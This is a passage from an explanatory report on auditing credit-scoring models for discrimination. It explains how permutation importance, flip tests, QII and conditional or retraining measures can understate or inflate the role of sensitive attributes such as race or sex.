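Sex passes narrowly. It also passes under squared error, with a mean of 277 and a standard deviation of 115, but this doesn't independently confirm the result, because R² is squared error on a different scale. The mean is about 2.4 standard deviations above zero either way. Percentage error is a different measure because it divides each mistake by the true value, which gives more weight to mistakes about people with low outcomes. Sex is missing from the printed list for that measure, so the reader can't tell whether it narrowly failed or scored near zero. An audit should print the sensitive attribute's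 score whether or not it passes.

A standard deviation across shuffles is also a poor guide to whether the ranking would hold. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves that, for two independent scores, the sum of their variances divided by the squared gap between their means is an upper limit on the chance that they come out in the wrong order. For single shuffles of blood pressure and sex, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. For averages of 30 shuffles, it is about 0.05, taking the printed means as the true ones. Another 30 shuffles of the same records would therefore almost certainly rank blood pressure above sex again, but records from other patients might produce a different order.

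Neuhof and Benjamini deal with that problem by putting confidence intervals around the ranks themselves. They test every pair of inputs, correct for the number of tests, and count how many inputs are clearly more or less important than each one. In an example using SHAP scores on 50 bicycle-hire records, the working-day column ranked fourth of seven, with an interval from third to fifth.

### Why two standard deviations is a screen

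Sample size affects which columns pass the scikit-learn rule. In the coin-tossing model that follows A for a tenth of applicants, A has an importance of 0.03. On 100 typical records, only about 10 decisions depend on A and the standard deviation across shuffles is about 0.016, so A narrowly fails. On 1,000 records, the standard deviation is about 0.005 and A passes easily. The model relies on A equally in both cases, so failing the rule does not show that a model ignores a column.

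Replacing the standard deviation with the standard error would be even worse. Suppose a model approves people according to a column of coin tosses and happens to be right about 52 of 100. Shuffling the column lowers accuracy to 50% on average, so its importance is 0.02. After 5,100 shuffles the standard error would be 0.0007, and the useless column's importance would be 28 standard errors above zero.

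The ovarian cancer study *Cancer Stem Cell Markers* risks this kind of mistake. It reports measuring each input's importance 30 times on every trained model and its test set, then running a significance test on all 5,100 resulting scores per input together. Repeated shuffles of the same patients don't add new patients, so p-values from such a test are likely to be too small.

A significance test needs a null distribution, the range of scores that would arise if the column carried no information. For a fixed model, the shuffles can supply one. If a column had no connection with the outcome or with any other input, its original order would be just one more random order. The auditor can therefore count how many shuffled tables have a loss as low as the original and compute:

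- p-value = (1 + that count) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

The scikit-learn rule is loosely similar to this test. A useless column would pass it about 2% of the time if the shuffled losses followed a bell curve, but the rule includes no check that they do. Even in the proper test, a low p-value may reflect a link between group and district rather than between group and repayment. The proper test also needs more shuffles than an average does, because the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 31, or 0.032, with 30 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

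Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, build the null distribution by shuffling the outcomes instead of the column. They wanted to correct random forests' preference for categorical inputs with many categories. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* explains the steps:

1. Shuffle the outcomes across the records, leaving all the inputs in place.
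2. Train a new forest on these meaningless outcomes and record each column's importance.
3. Repeat many times, so that each column has its own set of null scores.
4. Take as the p-value the share of null scores at least as high as the real one.

Keeping the inputs together preserves the links between group, district and income. To train fewer models, Altmann and colleagues' method can also fit a standard curve, such as a normal distribution, to a smaller number of null scores. The test checks whether training on these data would produce such a high score by chance. This suits a lender checking its own training process, but an outside auditor who can only run the finished model cannot use the test.

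*AICO* (2025) uses a different kind of test, based on an input's effect on each record. It sorts these effects from smallest to largest and takes the limit of a confidence interval from the sorted list. A random draw decides borderline cases so that, under the method's assumptions, the interval has exactly the stated coverage.

Testing several attributes raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to 14% for three independent tests at the 5% level. Burk and colleagues recommend controlling this chance when the purpose is to confirm a finding, for example with the Bonferroni-Holm correction. For race, sex and age, that method requires the lowest p-value to be at or below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next at or below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last at or below 0.05. For exploratory work, they consider it sufficient to meet a looser standard that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results.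 An audit that could lead to an accusation of discrimination should use the stricter standard.

### What to put in the report

*Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025), a breast cancer study, reports the spread of its importance scores in more detail than most papers. It describes five-fold cross-validation with five shuffles per fold, and summarises the 25 scores for each input by their mean, their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and the share above zero. This is useful, but the percentiles mix all three sources of variation, and with only five trained models they describe the spread but are not a confidence interval.

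An audit report should keep the sources apart and state:

- the number of held-out records and how the auditor chose them
- the loss, and the original and shuffled values of it
- the number of shuffles, or the use of all pairs
- the standard error due to shuffling, labelled as such
- a confidence interval for the sample of people, and the method behind it
- whether anyone retrained the model, how many times, and whether the training records changed
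- how the auditor handled missing entries
- any significance test, its null hypothesis and the number of attributes tested

For Model 1, the entry could read: "On 1,000 randomly chosen held-out records, shuffling column A raised the share of wrong decisions from 0.20 to 0.50, an importance of 0.30 (30 shuffles, standard error from shuffling 0.003). The 95% confidence interval for the sample of applicants is 0.275 to 0.325. No entries were missing. We did not run a significance test. We also did not retrain the model, so these figures apply only to the version we tested."

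## When decisions change but accuracy does not

Permutation importance measures the change in a model's accuracy when a column is shuffled, so changed decisions affect the score only if overall accuracy also changes. The score can therefore be zero even when an attribute decides every case. For the same reason, the group column scored zero under the exclusion rule, even though that rule refused 50 high-income applicants because of their group.

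### Errors that cancel

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group 1 and 500 in group 0, and half of each group would repay. The lender approves everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. It is right about 250 people in each group, so its accuracy is 50%.

When an auditor shuffles the group column, on average half of the applicants receive the other group's code, and the decision flips for every applicant whose code changes.

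| Change in decision | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, then refused | 125 (right to wrong) | 125 (wrong to right) |
| Refused, then approved | 125 (wrong to right) | 125 (right to wrong) |

The shuffle creates 250 new mistakes and corrects 250 old ones. Accuracy is still 50% and the permutation importance of group is zero, although half of all decisions have changed. More shuffles won't help, because the average over every pair of records is also exactly 50%. A different loss won't help either, because the model uses only group, and group carries no information about repayment.

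With two possible decisions, every flip either creates a mistake or corrects one. When the loss is the share of wrong decisions, this gives two formulas:

- permutation importance = share of decisions going from right to wrong − share going from wrong to right
- share of changed decisions = share going from right to wrong + share going from wrong to right

For Model 1 in the example of the thousand loans, the importance is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 and the share of changed decisions is 0.50. The importance cannot exceed the share of changed decisions, so an importance of 0.30 means that shuffling changes at least 30% of decisions on average. An importance of zero sets no upper limit on that share. With three or more classes, a decision can also change from one wrong answer to another without changing the share of wrong decisions.

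As with the exclusion rule's high-income applicants, the errors cancel because both groups repay at the same rate, which doesn't have to be 50%. A lender that rejects a group as creditworthy as everyone else therefore gets a score of zero, even though such discrimination is arguably the least defensible kind.

An accuracy of 50% would make an auditor suspicious, but a much more accurate model can have the same problem. Suppose the lender decides 800 of the 1,000 applications by income, with 95% accuracy, and the other 200 applicants are borderline cases who are as likely to default as to repay. The lender approves the 100 borderline applicants in group 1 and refuses the 100 in group 0. On average, it makes the right decision for 860 people, and no other way of deciding the borderline cases would improve that. Group determines the decision for 200 people, but its permutation importance is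 zero.

### Why a small group lowers the score

If a minority makes up a share p of the records, shuffling gives each of its members a majority code with probability 1 − p. Each member of the majority receives a minority code with probability p. The share of records whose entry changes is therefore:

- p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 50% when the groups are equal in size, but only 9.5% when the minority is 5% of the records. The table below shows results for Model 1, which refuses everyone coded 0, in populations with different shares of such people. The model classifies 80% of each group correctly in every population.

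| Share coded 0 | Entries changed by shuffling | Importance of A | Model reliance on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.19 | 1.96 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.057 | 1.29 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.012 | 1.06 |

The attribute decides every application in all four rows. An auditor who saw only an importance of 0.012 might well dismiss the attribute as minor, even though the model rejects every minority applicant.

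Fisher and colleagues derive a similar result for squared error. For a model that always predicts the true average outcome for people with the same inputs, reliance on a yes-or-no input exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of people with one of the two values. This holds if the input's effects and the unexplained variation stay the same as p changes. If everyone in the records has the same value, the reliance is exactly 1, even if the model would treat someone with the other value differently.

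Auditors should therefore report the original and shuffled losses separately for each group. In the 5% row, shuffling raises the loss among people coded 0 from 0.20 to 0.77, an importance of 0.57, but raises it only from 0.20 to 0.23 among everyone else. However, estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 50 minority members in 1,000 records, the 95% confidence interval around 0.57 runs from about 0.36 to 0.78.

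Results by group can also reveal errors that cancel between groups. Under the exclusion rule, shuffling raises the loss in group A from 0.18 to 0.38 and lowers it in group B from 0.58 to 0.38. The two importances are 0.20 and −0.20, which average to zero. But if half of each group would repay, as in the first example in this section, the errors also cancel within each group, and both importances are zero.

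### Switching every person's value

A flip test, which switches the attribute in every record and counts the changed decisions, avoids both problems. It involves no random draws, and it changes everyone's entry regardless of group size. It changes all 1,000 decisions in the first example, 200 for the lender with borderline cases, and 100% in every row of the table of group sizes. If the attribute has more than two values, the auditor can repeat the test with each alternative.

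Researchers have long run similar tests on human employers, called correspondence audits, in which they send out matched applications that differ only in a sign of a protected characteristic, such as a name. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, automated the idea for software that ranks job candidates. They had language models write 100 base résumés for 5 jobs, along with variants that added a signal of sex, age, disability or another characteristic. For every variant, the average change in score and the changes in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance. The average absolute change in rank, which does not let rises and falls cancel, produced borderline results. But the neutral baseline also produced a borderline result, so such a result isn't necessarily evidence of bias.

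Flips in opposite directions can cancel too, so auditors should count them separately. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes one rate for unfavourable decisions that become favourable and another for the reverse. Yashwant and colleagues include McNemar's test among their significance tests, which compares the number of flips in each direction. If 40 decisions flipped each way, McNemar's test would find no difference, even though 80 decisions depended on the attribute.

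The auditor also has to decide what else to change in each record. If a person's sex changes from male to female, another column should no longer list them as a "husband". *Fairness Invariants* (2026) therefore updates the columns that depend on the attribute along with it. Columns that are only correlated with the attribute are harder to handle. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that changing race but not zip code in a segregated city may describe a kind of person who is very rare in the real population. It instead compares each person with a real member of the other group who has similar finances, without claiming that the comparison shows cause and effect.

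A flip test, like the share of wrong decisions, misses score changes that don't cross the approval threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that when a candidate is far below the threshold, protected attributes can make up much of the explanation for the score without putting the decision at risk. Near the threshold, even a small contribution can change the outcome. If a lender also uses its scores to set interest rates, the auditor should report how far each score moves as well as the number of flips.

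### Quantitative input influence

An auditor can also keep the random replacement of permutation importance and leave accuracy out of the calculation. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, do this with a family of measures they call QII. They choose a "quantity of interest", which can be any statistic of the model's decisions, and compute:

- influence of an input = quantity on the real records − quantity after random draws from the column replace the input

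If the quantity measured is the chance that people keep the decision they received, the average influence is the share of decisions that change. For the lender that approves only group 1, that share is 0.5.

Datta and colleagues tested the measure on two datasets. The models trained on Adult, a set of American census records, predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. The models trained on the other dataset, a survey of young Americans, predicted whether a person had a history of arrests. The researchers trained four types of classifier on each dataset, once with gender as an input and once without.

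| Logistic regression | Adult | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of gender, as an input | 0.036 | 0.135 |
| Influence of gender, left out | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of gender with decisions, as an input | 0.218 | 0.265 |
| Correlation of gender with decisions, left out | 0.215 | 0.253 |

Removing gender from the model's inputs barely changed the correlations, because other inputs carried much of the same information. Gender's influence fell to zero, as it must for anything that isn't an input. The other three classifiers showed the same pattern.

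In another experiment, the researchers assigned people random ZIP codes and, in a growing share of those codes, automatically gave everyone in the protected group a negative decision. The influence of gender in the Adult data rose almost in proportion to that share. This is good evidence that the measure tracks direct discrimination, although the researchers had built in the discrimination.

QII has the same problem with small groups as permutation importance. If 5% of people belong to the minority, random replacement changes only 9.5% of the entries, so the influence can't exceed 0.095 even when the attribute decides every case. The Adult data are about two thirds male, so an influence of 0.036 implies that reversing everyone's gender would change roughly 5% to 11% of decisions, depending on how many of the changed decisions are women's and how many are men's.

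Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that affect the decision only in combination. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that approves only people who are both old and rich. It still refuses a young person with a low income if only age or only income changes. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined in the Adult data, no single input had any influence on the decision. They therefore replace several inputs together, and a flip test needs to do the same. Neither measure shows whether the changed decisions were right, so neither can replace the two losses.

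### The change in the group gap

Datta and colleagues also use the group gap as the quantity of interest. The auditor gives the model a shuffled column but calculates approval rates by each person's real group. For the lender that approves only group 1, the gap is 100 percentage points before the shuffle and averages zero afterwards, so the attribute accounts for the whole gap.

In the Adult data, marital status had the largest effect of any input on the gap between men and women. Replacing its values at random narrowed the gap by 9 points, compared with 7 points for sex itself. In the arrests data, replacing race narrowed the racial gap by only 1 point, while replacing drug history widened it by 8. Drug history was correlated with race, but the model's use of it made the gap smaller. An auditor who removed every input correlated with race could therefore have made the outcomes less equal.

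*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar score that works with several definitions of the gap, such as the difference between groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model identifies. For each column, the auditor subtracts the average gap over several shuffles from the original gap, without retraining the model. The researchers used random numbers to generate the explanations for their 48-person parole study, so the study doesn't test whether the score works on a real model.

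Datta and colleagues use the absolute value of the gap, so if shuffling turned a 20-point advantage for men into a 20-point advantage for women, they would record no change. Daish and colleagues keep the sign, so they would record a change of 40 points.

But a gap can also be zero because opposite effects cancel. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) makes this point about inputs, some of which may favour a group while others count against it. A single attribute can also have opposite effects on different people. Suppose the lender with 200 applicants adopted a fourth rule, the crossed rule, which approves high-income people only in group A and low-income people only in group B. The rule would approve 50% of each group.

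| Measure for the group column | Group rule | District rule | Exclusion rule | Crossed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Decisions changed by shuffling (QII) | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Decisions changed by a flip test | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Group gap before the shuffle | 50 points | 30 points | 80 points | 0 points |
| Group gap after the shuffle | 0 points | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |

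The crossed rule uses both group and income to decide every application, but the gap between groups is zero before and after the shuffle. The crossed rule's negative importance would be a warning sign to an auditor who knew to look for negative values. The district rule's gap stays at 30 points after the shuffle because that rule works through a proxy for group.

### Measuring the gap after retraining

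Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, define two scores for an input's effect on bias, which can be the group gap or another measure of unequal treatment:

- permutation score = bias of a model trained on data with the column shuffled − bias of the original model
- occlusion score = bias of a model trained without the column − bias of the original model

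A negative score means that the bias falls when the column loses its information, so the column was making outcomes less equal. The permutation score requires a new model for every column, which makes it closer to retraining importance than to ordinary permutation importance. Retraining importance is the rise in loss when an analyst trains a new model without a column. Little and colleagues write that earlier work by Datta and colleagues did not compute differences in bias after a permutation, but the QII measure for the group gap does this for a fixed model.

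They first tried both scores on simulated data with 1,000 records and ten columns. Each record had a 20% chance of belonging to the protected group. The first five columns helped to predict the outcome, and the first two also had a higher average in the protected group. With random forests, both methods gave those two columns strongly negative fairness scores, as the researchers had expected. The sensitive attribute was not one of the ten columns, so the simulation tested whether the scores could find proxies for it but not whether they could detect its direct use.

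Little and colleagues then analysed two real datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. They used only the occlusion score, which they estimated by training 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the records and a random fifth of the columns. They scored each column by comparing the average bias of all the models with that of the models trained without it.

| | Adult | German Credit |
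|---|---|---|
| People | 45,222 | 1,000 |
| Columns after encoding | 96 | 56 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Fairness score (higher is fairer) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Main findings | "Relationship: Husband" harmed fairness most; hours worked per week harmed fairness but helped accuracy | Loan duration and credit amount helped accuracy without harming fairness |

The result for "husband" is plausible because nearly everyone in that category is male. But neither case study tests the permutation score or examines a model that a lender uses. Little and colleagues acknowledge that the permutation score may not reflect a column's contribution when other columns are correlated with both it and the sensitive attribute. The new model can then use those columns to reproduce much of the gap, so the score may be close to zero even if the original model relied heavily on the column. An outside auditor usually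 couldn't calculate either score for a lender's model, because both require the lender's training data and training method. The gap measures of Datta and colleagues and of Daish and colleagues need only the finished model and a set of records, plus the real outcomes if the chosen definition of the gap uses them.

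## Why correlated features distort the score

Sensitive attributes in a lender's records are usually correlated with other features. District, occupation and marital status, for example, may all carry some of the same information as race or sex. This overlap can distort an attribute's permutation importance in either direction. The score is too low when a model draws the same signal from several columns, because shuffling one column leaves the signal in the others. It can be too high when shuffling creates records of people who could not exist, because the model then has to extrapolate to combinations of inputs that are rare or absent in its training data.

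### One signal in two columns

The effect of spreading is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error as the loss, the average importance over all shuffles is:

- permutation importance = 2 × coefficient² × variance of the column

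Because the formula squares the coefficient, half the coefficient gives a quarter of the importance.

For the thousand loans, a linear model would predict a repayment probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × A, which is 0.8 for people coded 1 and 0.2 for people coded 0. Column A has a variance of 0.25, so its importance is 2 × 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.18. If the lender's file also contained an identical copy of A, some training methods, such as ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, would split the 0.6 equally between the two columns. Every applicant would get the same prediction as before, but the importance of each column would be only 0.045. As with the three columns for sex, adding the separate scores gives too low a total, here 0.09, while shuffling both columns as a block gives the full 0.18.

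Any two coefficients that add up to 0.6, not just an equal split, produce the same predictions for real applicants, because their two entries always match.

| Coefficients of the two copies | Importance of the first | Importance of the second | Importance of both as a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
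| 0.9 and −0.3 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.18 |

Sengupta and colleagues treat consistency under such duplication as an axiom of reliable explanation. In their example, storing temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change how important temperature appears. The block score meets that standard, but the single-column scores above do not.

The last row of the table shows a different problem from the two rows above it. The first copy of the feature scores more than twice the original importance because shuffling it gives some applicants a 1 in one copy and a 0 in the other. No real applicant has such a record, and the model predicts probabilities of 1.1 and −0.1 for these records.

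### The breast cancer example

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows how far splitting can go in a real dataset. The example trains a random forest of 100 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, many of which overlap heavily, such as a cell nucleus's radius, perimeter and area. The forest is right about 97% of the test cases. Yet shuffling any one measurement lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, and the changes on the test data look like chance. Someone who read only the scores would conclude that an excellent classifier used none of its inputs.

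Random forests are prone to this distortion because each split in a tree considers only a random selection of the columns. If radius is not in the selection, the tree can use perimeter, which is correlated with it, so the forest depends a little on each. Shuffling one column then makes some trees vote incorrectly but rarely changes the majority vote.

The example fixes this by clustering correlated columns, keeping one from each cluster and training a new forest. The new forest is still right about 97% of the time, and its scores are no longer all close to zero. This works well for someone studying tumours, but an auditor who did it would be testing a different model from the one the lender uses. The example's code also keeps whichever column comes first in the table, so if group and district fell into one cluster and district came first, group would drop out of the analysis. Shuffling the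 whole cluster as a block avoids both problems.

### People who cannot exist

Hooker and Mentch illustrate extrapolation with a model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. If a dataset has 500 men and 500 women, and 20 of the women are pregnant, shuffling the pregnancy column produces on average 10 pregnant women and 10 pregnant men. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which random replacement can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband".

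Combinations that are merely unusual cause a milder form of the same problem. Among the thousand loans, A and P differ for only 100 people, but after A is shuffled they differ for 500. A has an importance of 0.30 for Model 1, and 0.27 of that comes from rows that the shuffle moved into these unusual combinations. This does no harm for Model 1, because it ignores P. But a more flexible model might have learned very little about people whose A and P differ, and most of its score would then depend on unreliable predictions.

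### Hooker and Mentch's simulations

Hooker and Mentch measured the distortion on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. They generated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and calculated the outcome as a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had 0, and the other four had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent except the first two, which in one version of the experiment had a correlation of 0.9. Each dataset had 2,000 records. They fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, then ranked the features from least to most important.

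When the features were independent, all three models ranked them correctly, including the tie among the first five. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still ranked all the features correctly. The random forest and the neural network ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

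The paper's text gives the number of simulations behind this result as 50 in two places, but the chart's caption gives it as 10 models. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), a revised version that a journal published in 2021, repeats both numbers. The caption is probably wrong.

Larger samples reduced the distortion but did not always remove it. In another experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the first two coefficients to 0.8, so that both features should have ranked below the three with a coefficient of 1. They tried samples from 100 to 5,000 records and correlations from 0 to 0.9. In small samples, any correlation made the pair look more important than those three. With weak correlations, the error disappeared as the sample grew. With strong correlations, it shrank, but the pair's average rank never fell below 5, when it should have been 4.

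#### Why trees extrapolate badly

In a simpler simulation, the outcome equals the first feature plus noise, the second feature has no effect, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. When the features are plotted against each other, the records lie along the diagonal, and the top-left and bottom-right corners are empty.

A decision tree divides this chart into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each one. Every rectangle must contain some records, so one that covers an empty corner must also extend to the diagonal. If a record has both features at 0.1 and a shuffle changes the second to 0.9, the correct prediction is still about 0.1. But some trees place the new point in a rectangle with records that have both features near 0.9, and predict about 0.9. The error rises sharply, and the second feature looks important although it has no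 effect on the outcome.

This explains why a useless feature's score is inflated, but not why both features' scores are inflated when both matter. Hooker and Mentch attribute the second effect to how trees choose their splits. Two correlated features together carry a stronger signal than either would alone, so the trees split on one or the other more often.

Neural networks go wrong in a different way. When the researchers trained 100 networks on the same kind of data, their predictions were similar along the diagonal but varied widely in the empty corners. This variation raises the loss after a shuffle, which raises the score.

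#### Later evidence

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature experiment with 50 datasets in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The random forest's scores were again inflated and the linear model's were not, but this time the neural network's scores also stayed close to those for independent features. Their network explained about 99% of the variation in new data, compared with 85% for the forest. A network that has learned a straight-line relationship this well may continue it into the corners with no training data, so whether a network's scores are inflated seems to depend on the particular network and its training.

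Linear models are not always safe either. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one to the Boston housing data, which has 506 records of house values, and included terms that multiply pairs of inputs. The model predicted well, explaining about 92% of the variation in the test data. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots then raised the squared error by about 220. That made the predictions much worse than predicting the average value for every house, which would give an error of about 84. When the researchers restricted the shuffle to values that fitted each record's other inputs, the score fell to 0.72. The random forest's scores changed far less. Hooker and Mentch's proof covers only models that add up their inputs, and multiplying inputs can produce enormous predictions for unusual combinations.

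### What measures without extrapolation report

Hooker and Mentch also scored the ten features with four measures that avoid most extrapolation. Each measure draws new values that fit a record's other inputs, retrains the model after the column has lost its information, or does both. On 10 simulated datasets of 200 records, all four measures ranked the features in the same order, allowing for random variation, and lowered the scores of the correlated pair.

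Scores from a measure of the first kind don't necessarily follow the coefficients. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that such a measure, applied to the true formula, gives each of the correlated features a score of 0.033, compared with 0.167 if they were independent. This is below the 0.044 of the feature whose coefficient is only 0.5. Hooker and Mentch call this reduction the "compensation effect", because one feature can make up for the loss of the other. An auditor who switched to such a measure would avoid using impossible people but could make a sensitive attribute with a close proxy look trivial.

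The researchers then compared ordinary permutation importance with a measure that retrains the model, using real records of hourly bicycle hire. A random forest predicted the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features. Many features had similar ranks under both measures, but temperature ranked high on the ordinary score and quite low after retraining. The records also include a "feels like" temperature, the season and the month, which probably replaced most of the missing information. Someone using the ordinary score to choose inputs might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have made a later model worse. Unlike the simulations, this comparison has no known right answer, so it can't show which measure is correct.

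### Are unrealistic inputs a fair test?

An auditor might reply that it doesn't matter if permutation creates impossible people. The lender's model is a fixed function, the auditor wants to know how it responds to the group column, and strange inputs are a normal way to test software. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends a similar position for SHAP. It argues from causal inference that the relevant quantity is what happens when someone sets an input to a value, not what an observer would expect after seeing that value. On this view, it is a mistake to try to improve the method by drawing only realistic combinations of inputs.

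Hooker and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish describing a known function from learning about the relationship behind the data, and say they are concerned with the second, not with a "model audit" of a fixed function. Much of their evidence concerns scores that misrepresent the formula behind the data. If a forest has wrongly learned to respond to an irrelevant feature in a region without data, its predictions there do depend on that feature, so a positive score accurately describes the forest.

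Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, treat the model as fixed but still consider extrapolation a serious flaw. They disagree with Hooker and colleagues' preference for realistic replacement values because they regard underestimation as just as bad. For a linear model whose inputs have a correlation of 0.9, using realistic replacement values cuts a feature's score to 19% of its ordinary value, however large the coefficient. Zhu and Apley propose adding up the effects of many small changes to the input, which keeps each step close to real records. They also point out that correlations can change. If a lender expands into a city where both groups live in every district, customers with combinations of features that were rare in its old records will become common.

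Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that, for SHAP, neither approach is better in general. A different approach works better in each of their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

For an audit, the objection is right about whether a model responds to an attribute but wrong about how much. If changing only the group entry changes a model's output, the model uses group, even if the altered record is odd. But permutation importance is an average over a population in which the attribute is unrelated to anything else, and no lender serves such a population. The linear models with two copies of A all make the same prediction for any given real applicant, yet the first copy's importance ranges from 0.045 to 0.405 across them. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) raises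 the related concern that explanations ignoring the links between inputs might be consistent among neural networks and among tree models trained on the same data, but not between the two types.

After a shuffle, the auditor also compares the model's prediction for a pregnant man with what happened to the real man, who was not pregnant. The altered record has no correct answer, so calling the prediction a mistake has little meaning. A flip test avoids this problem because it never uses the outcome.

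### The TRIP test for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a statistical test of whether shuffling a column makes a random forest extrapolate. It relies on the fact that each tree predicts from the training records in a single leaf. If those records are far from the person whose outcome the tree is predicting, the tree is extrapolating. The test works as follows:

1. Add a baseline column of random numbers to the training data, then train the forest. The baseline has no connection with any other column.
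2. Shuffle the column under test. For each record, measure the average distance to the training records that share its leaves, across all the trees.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline column instead.
4. Subtract the baseline distance from the column's distance for each record, and average the differences.
5. Randomly swap the two labels within each record's pair many times, recalculating the average each time. The p-value is the share of these averages that are more extreme than the real one.

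A low p-value means that shuffling the column takes records further from their leaf companions than shuffling pure noise does.

Foote and Krizanc tried the test on simulated datasets of 500 records and eight features, generating each kind of dataset ten times. When two features had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for every independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Each nearly determines the other, but their correlation is zero, so a table of correlations would not have shown the problem. The results were less clear at a correlation of 0.25, where the middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and the ordinary scores were only slightly inflated. Foote and Krizanc warn against applying the usual 0.05 threshold mechanically.

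Another test used data on 178 wines with 13 chemical features. The features whose ordinary scores most exceeded their conditional scores, including proline and alcohol, generally had lower p-values than the rest.

The test fails when there are many features, because all distances become similar. In datasets of 50 to 150 records, p-values for correlated features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. To avoid this, the researchers condense the features into a few combinations before training. In a simulation with 150 features, this produced six combinations that showed no sign of extrapolation. In prostate cancer data, they reduced 630 genes to seven combinations, three of which still showed signs of it. Condensing would be of little use in an audit of race or sex if it mixed that attribute with other features.

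Foote and Krizanc also treat conditional importance as the true value and count any excess in the ordinary score as inflation. But conditional importance is lower for correlated features even in a linear model that extrapolates perfectly, so part of that excess is not an error. The test's distances are still informative because they don't depend on which score is right. However, an outside auditor can seldom calculate them, because the test requires the training data, access to the trees and a forest trained with the extra column.

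### Checks an auditor can run

Simpler checks need only the model and a good set of records. An auditor can first train a separate model to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other inputs, and compare its accuracy on held-out data with the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. In the thousand loans, predicting A from P is correct for 90% of people, compared with 50% for guessing. If a flexible model does no better than guessing, neither splitting nor extrapolation is likely to affect the attribute's score much. When one group is very small, AUC is a better measure than accuracy, as it is for rare outcomes.

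Next, the auditor lists combinations that cannot occur, such as a husband who has never married, and counts the shuffled rows that contain them. For combinations that are only rare, the auditor can count the shuffled rows whose combination appears fewer than, say, five times in the original records. It also helps to calculate how much of the rise in loss comes from these rows. If nearly all of it does, the score describes how the model treats people the lender seldom or never meets. Borgonovo and colleagues also suggest plotting the model's predictions before and after the shuffle. In the Boston data, ordinary shuffling produced a long tail of extreme predictions, which disappeared when they restricted the shuffle.

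Finally, the auditor can shuffle the attribute and the columns that predict it together as a block, and compare the block's score with the attribute's own. In the linear model with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.3, one copy scores 0.045 and the block scores 0.18, which points to splitting. With coefficients of 0.9 and −0.3, the first copy scores 0.405, more than the whole block. Breaking the link between the columns must therefore have harmed the predictions more than losing their information did, which points to extrapolation.

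A block score, which measures importance by shuffling several columns together, cannot show which of them the model used. The joint test of race and district has the same limitation. Shuffling A and P together gives an importance of 0.30 for Model 1 and 0.24 for Model 2, although Model 2 ignores A. A flip test, which changes only A and checks whether the predictions change, can distinguish the two models.

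## Conditional shuffling and retraining as alternatives

An auditor who wants to avoid creating impossible people can shuffle the attribute only among applicants who are otherwise alike, or can leave the records as they are and train a new model without the attribute. These lead to different measures:

- conditional importance = a fixed model's loss after shuffling a column only among records that are alike in their other inputs − its original loss
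- retraining importance = the loss of a new model trained without the column − the loss of the model trained with it

*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives formulas for conditional importance, which runs one model on two versions of the test records, and retraining importance, which runs two models on the same test records.

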